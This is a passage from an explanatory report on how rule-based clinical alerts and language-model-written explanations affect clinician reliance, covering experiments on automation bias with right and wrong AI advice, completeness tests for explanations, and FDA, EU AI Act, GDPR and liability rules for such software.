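The language-model judges received a detailed list of what a complete response must contain, including grounds that weren't needed to reach the answer. Even so, one of them, Llama-3.1-70B, recognised only about 10% of the incomplete responses. Zhao and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on their own labels. It reached 69.2%, but at its chosen threshold it caught only 34% of the incomplete responses.

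The two studies don't contradict each other, because their judges had different tasks. Arunkumar's judges had to decide whether changing a few named facts would satisfy a short set of rules, while Zhao and colleagues' judges had to notice missing rules, conditions or evidence in long reasoning. Neither result is a good reason to use a judge where code can compare the text with the trace. A judge is more useful for parts code can't check, such as medical background the model added.

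### No clinical test found

Searches found no clinical study that scores generated explanations against the exact rules behind a decision, though one may exist. The closest studies each lack part of this test. *Walk the Talk?* uses medical questions, but a language model makes the decisions instead of explicit rules. Klymenko's study separates the decision from the explanation, but it covers industrial equipment. Its detectors also choose a single cause, so it can't test whether an explanation leaves out a second or third reason.

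*Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* describes a rule-based model that predicts the risks of breast radiotherapy and converts the rules behind a prediction into a simpler list or chart of clinical factors. Participants rated these versions as easier to interpret than the raw rules, but their ratings don't show whether the simpler versions left out an important condition from the rules.

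MedDEx, the guideline system described earlier, would be well suited to the missing test. Lu and colleagues fixed its rules before the evaluation, so researchers could compare each written recommendation with the path followed through the rules and count the conditions it omits or adds. They would have to assess the model's choice among several permitted treatments separately, because no rule determines it.

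A hospital could start much smaller, with the 27 combinations of true, false and unknown for the three antibiotic rules. Of these, 19 block the order. At least two rules fire in seven of the 19, and in another nine, one rule fires and at least one other is undecided. If an explanation must mention every rule that fired and every rule left undecided, a model that always named only one firing rule would give a true explanation in all 19 cases but a complete one in only three.

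## What readers and the law need from the explanation

A clinician who reads an accurate account of why a rule fired may still make a worse decision, because the rule or the facts it was applied to may be wrong. Researchers study this by giving clinicians both right and wrong advice and showing the reasons to only some of the clinicians. A good explanation should lead clinicians to follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice.

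### Experiments with right and wrong advice

In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary AI model, and others with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the prediction.

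Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The predictions changed that figure as follows:

| Source of the advice | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps should have exposed the biased models by highlighting parts of the image that had nothing to do with the diagnosis. They recovered only about two of the lost points, which could be due to chance. But a heat map is hard to read and gives no reason, so this result is weak evidence of how well a sentence naming a rule and a fact would work.

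A more specific explanation can make people more likely to accept advice without making them better at judging it. In 2024 Drew Prinster and colleagues gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw a box around the suspected abnormality, while others saw similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was right, physicians who saw the box were accurate about 93% of the time, compared with 85% for the others. When the advice was wrong, both groups were accurate only about a quarter of the time. Physicians also accepted advice with a box more quickly, whether or not it was correct.

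Even very experienced radiologists follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating. The suggestions were all right for the first ten, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. These figures do not predict error rates in a clinic, because the suggestions came without explanations and almost a third of those after the first ten were wrong.

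The same review calls it plausible that fluent text makes clinicians defer more, but found no study that tested this directly. Maxime Kayser and colleagues came close to testing it in 2024, when they asked 85 healthcare practitioners to check an AI's findings on chest X-rays. Written explanations made the practitioners rely too heavily on the AI, and adding a heat map to the text reduced this overreliance. In a 2025 study outside medicine, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with a language model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on the wrong answers when the model also gave sources.

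### Over-reliance on language models

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested language-model advice on 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received sound recommendations.

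GPT-4o is an old model, but the researchers introduced the errors themselves, so a better model would not change the result much. In practice, a better model would make such errors less often, which might also make doctors less watchful. Every group used a language model, so the trial can't show whether the advice helps overall.

More senior readers seem less easily swayed by a model's risk estimates. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, the odds of being swayed were about 90% lower at the higher of two training levels. The residents read written descriptions instead of images, and with only 20 residents, the true effect could be much smaller.

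*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. It also cites a study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice raised the probability of a right decision "by a factor of ten". The figure must refer to odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold. Wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were with no advice.

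These experiments mostly concern commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes these from omission errors, in which people fail to act because the system did not prompt them. A doctor who trusts the warfarin alert might stop checking for interactions and then prescribe the antibiotic on a day when the engine misses the warfarin. No explanation can prevent that mistake, because there is no alert to explain.

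### The missing trial

Searches found no trial that compared model-written and template text for the same alert and counted appropriate overrides. The experiments above are an imperfect substitute because their participants mostly began with an open question and received an answer, whereas a doctor who sees an interaction alert has already chosen a drug. Doctors also override most such alerts, so text that made doctors trust the alerts more might prevent some harm.

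A trial that measured only how often doctors accepted alerts could reward the wrong text. In the earlier example, a rule raised 90 correct alerts and 990 false ones. Suppose a hospital tries two new wordings, with these invented results:

| Alert text | Correct alerts accepted | False alerts accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present wording | 72 | 99 | 16% |
| More persuasive wording | 76 | 396 | 44% |
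| More informative wording | 81 | 50 | 12% |

The persuasive wording almost triples the acceptance rate, but it stops only four additional dangerous orders and leads doctors to change 297 additional safe ones. The informative wording stops nine additional dangerous orders and leads doctors to change fewer safe ones, yet it has the lowest acceptance rate of the three. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on AI safety in health care, therefore argues that the goal should be calibrated reliance, rather than more or less reliance.

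A hospital could run the missing trial by randomly assigning doctors to see either template text or model-written text based on the same trace. Experts who did not know which text a doctor had seen would then review a sample of accepted and overridden alerts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, measures diagnostic accuracy separately from agreement with wrong suggestions, and a trial of alerts would need to do the same. Any test that plants wrong facts would have to be run in a simulation, because it would be unsafe on a ward.

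Satisfaction surveys cannot show whether an alert was correct, because a clear explanation of a false alert would deserve the same clarity rating as a clear explanation of a true one. *From engineering principles to healthcare practice* (Domingues, 2026) describes a system with written safety rules and template explanations, which clinicians rated 6.2 out of 7 for clarity. The abstract also reports that guideline violations fell by 78%, from 18% to 6%, but that is a fall of 67%.

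### When good prose supports a bad alert

A hybrid system can add a convincing reason to a false fact. Suppose a note reads "warfarin stopped in March" and the extraction model records that the patient takes warfarin. The engine correctly applies its rule and blocks the antibiotic. The language model then writes:

> This patient takes warfarin. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole strengthens its effect and could cause serious bleeding.

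The text matches the trace, so it would pass a faithfulness check. Its second sentence is good pharmacology, but its first is false, and nothing in the wording gives the doctor a reason to doubt it. In Klymenko's monitoring system, the accepted explanations of wrong verdicts also repeated the wrong cause. In the interview study *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, some German trainees in general practice called fluent, plausible answers persuasive, and three recalled cases where a model's output nearly swayed them too far. The interviews can't measure how often that happens.

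The same alert could instead read:

> Blocked because the record lists warfarin. Source: discharge note, "warfarin stopped in March".

A doctor would see the mistake at once. This wording is less polished, but a template could produce it if the software stores the passage each fact came from. Kim's result on sources supports this design, though the participants had no medical training.

A language model could be more useful where the relevant details vary too much for a template. For an opioid allergy alert, it might add that the recorded reaction was nausea in 2015 and that the patient has taken a related drug twice since. The doctor could then override the alert for a good reason, and perhaps correct the allergy entry. These details are facts that the allergy rule didn't use, so the software should mark them as background and link each one to its source. Otherwise the doctor may think the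 rule engine used them. It is still unknown whether such text improves override decisions.

### US law: can the clinician review the basis?

Some clinical software counts as a medical device in the United States, which brings it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A 2016 law excludes certain decision support from that category. The agency's current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and replaced a version from three weeks earlier. According to a consultancy's transcript, Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software must meet four conditions to escape regulation as a device:

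1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's drugs or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations, without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

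An ordinary warfarin alert fits the conditions well. CITI Program, a training organisation, lists drug-interaction alerts among the guidance's typical examples for the third condition. A single potassium result counts as medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. A hard stop is difficult to reconcile with the third condition because it prevents an order instead of informing the doctor's choice. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements when software gives only one recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

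The fourth condition is the most relevant to explanations. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended use, the intended patients and the required inputs, and explain in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. CITI Program adds that the output should show missing inputs and factors specific to the patient. An explanation that leaves out the unknown allergy would therefore fail to meet both the guidance and the completeness test.

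Urgency can also prevent independent review. The 2026 guidance moved time-critical decisions to the fourth condition but, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), still does not define "time-critical". Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes a similar move for automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily.

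Adding a language model does not by itself turn the alert into a device. Covington describes the guidance as silent on AI. Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) reads it as applying one test to rule engines and generative AI alike, which is compatible with that silence but goes further than the FDA's own wording. Three changes could still affect the answer:

- If the model only rewords the trace, the doctor can still review the real basis, provided the rule and its facts remain visible. If the text blames kidney function when only the warfarin rule fired, the doctor reviews a basis that the engine never used.
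- If the model extracts the facts, the doctor needs to see the passages they came from, and the developer's account of validation should cover the extraction.
- If the model addresses patients, the exclusion does not apply, because it covers only software for health professionals.

The guidance is not binding, and software outside the device category has not passed any FDA safety test. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the agency is also considering a new framework for AI-enabled devices.

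### European law: rules, inference and the right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs. Recital 12, which guides interpretation of the Act, excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". A rule that blocks one antibiotic for patients on warfarin seems to fall within that exclusion.

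But the same recital counts "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as AI if they infer from knowledge that people have encoded. The European Commission's guidelines from February 2025 give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example. MYCIN would therefore probably be an AI system under the Act, even though people wrote all of its rules. The guidelines are not binding, and they set no sharp boundary between a simple alert and a system with hundreds of chained rules.

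A language model clearly infers its output, so adding one would probably bring the hybrid system under the Act. As adopted, the Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's assessment. Under EU device law, much software that informs treatment needs such an assessment. Developers of high-risk systems must keep logs, explain how to interpret the output and design for human oversight, including awareness of automation bias. A developer might argue that a separate program that only rewords finished decisions should not change the engine's status, but that argument would be weaker if the model also extracted the facts. In late 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties and loosening them for medical devices, so developers need to check the rules in force when they launch.

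The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for listed high-risk uses. These include eligibility for public benefits and emergency triage, but not medical devices in general.

Data-protection law applies to automated decisions whether or not the software counts as AI. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, with tighter limits for health data. People subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". An alert that a doctor actually considers normally falls outside Article 22 because the doctor decides. A hard stop could come closer to falling under it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

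The court clarified the duty to explain in February 2025, in a case brought after a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract following an automated credit check. It ruled that she was entitled to learn the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty. The court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, an idea close to recourse validity.

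A rule engine makes this duty easier to meet because the organisation can rerun the decision with different facts. But a language model that writes the explanation without seeing the rules may describe principles that the engine did not apply, which would not satisfy the court's standard.

### Who pays when the system is wrong

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, published a framework for clinical AI on 29 October 2026. It assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the software, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The AMA believes doctors should not have to be the last safeguard against faults in software that other people build and deploy. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework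 also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. Such clauses can require a customer to cover the vendor's losses from a lawsuit.

In November the AMA went further and called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to bear responsibility when they require physicians to use a product that then causes harm. One of the AMA's examples, the same kind of case as the false warfarin entry, is a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, where the physician may be unable to check the inputs.

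These are proposals from a group with an obvious interest in the outcome, and courts do not have to follow them. Applied to the warfarin order, a division on these lines might work as follows:

| What went wrong | Who would probably answer for it |
|---|---|
| The doctor overrode a correct, clearly explained alert | The doctor |
| The hospital wrote a bad rule or switched off a needed one | The hospital |
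| The vendor's model misread the note | The vendor, and perhaps the hospital that required its use |
| The generated text gave a false reason | The vendor, unless the hospital changed the prompt |

Courts have reached different results in existing cases. In an Alabama case over a death, the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. But in *Lowe v. Cerner*, a court accepted as viable a claim that a defective interface in drug-management software had misled physicians. ACSH, an American science-advocacy group, describes that case in its account of a review of 51 software-injury cases. *Lowe* may be the closer precedent for a misleading explanation because the claim concerned what the screen led doctors to believe.

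Investigators of such a case would need the trace, the exact text the doctor saw and the version of the model that wrote it. Those records could also be used against the doctor. A doctor could easily defend ignoring a general warning about interactions, but would find it harder to argue that the danger was unclear if the message had named the patient's warfarin and recommended a blood test.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, whether people wrote its rules or a model learned them. If an injured person would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect because of technical complexity, courts may presume one, provided that a defect is at least likely. A vendor with a readable rule and a complete trace should find it easier to rebut that presumption than one that has only the language model's own explanation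 of its decision.
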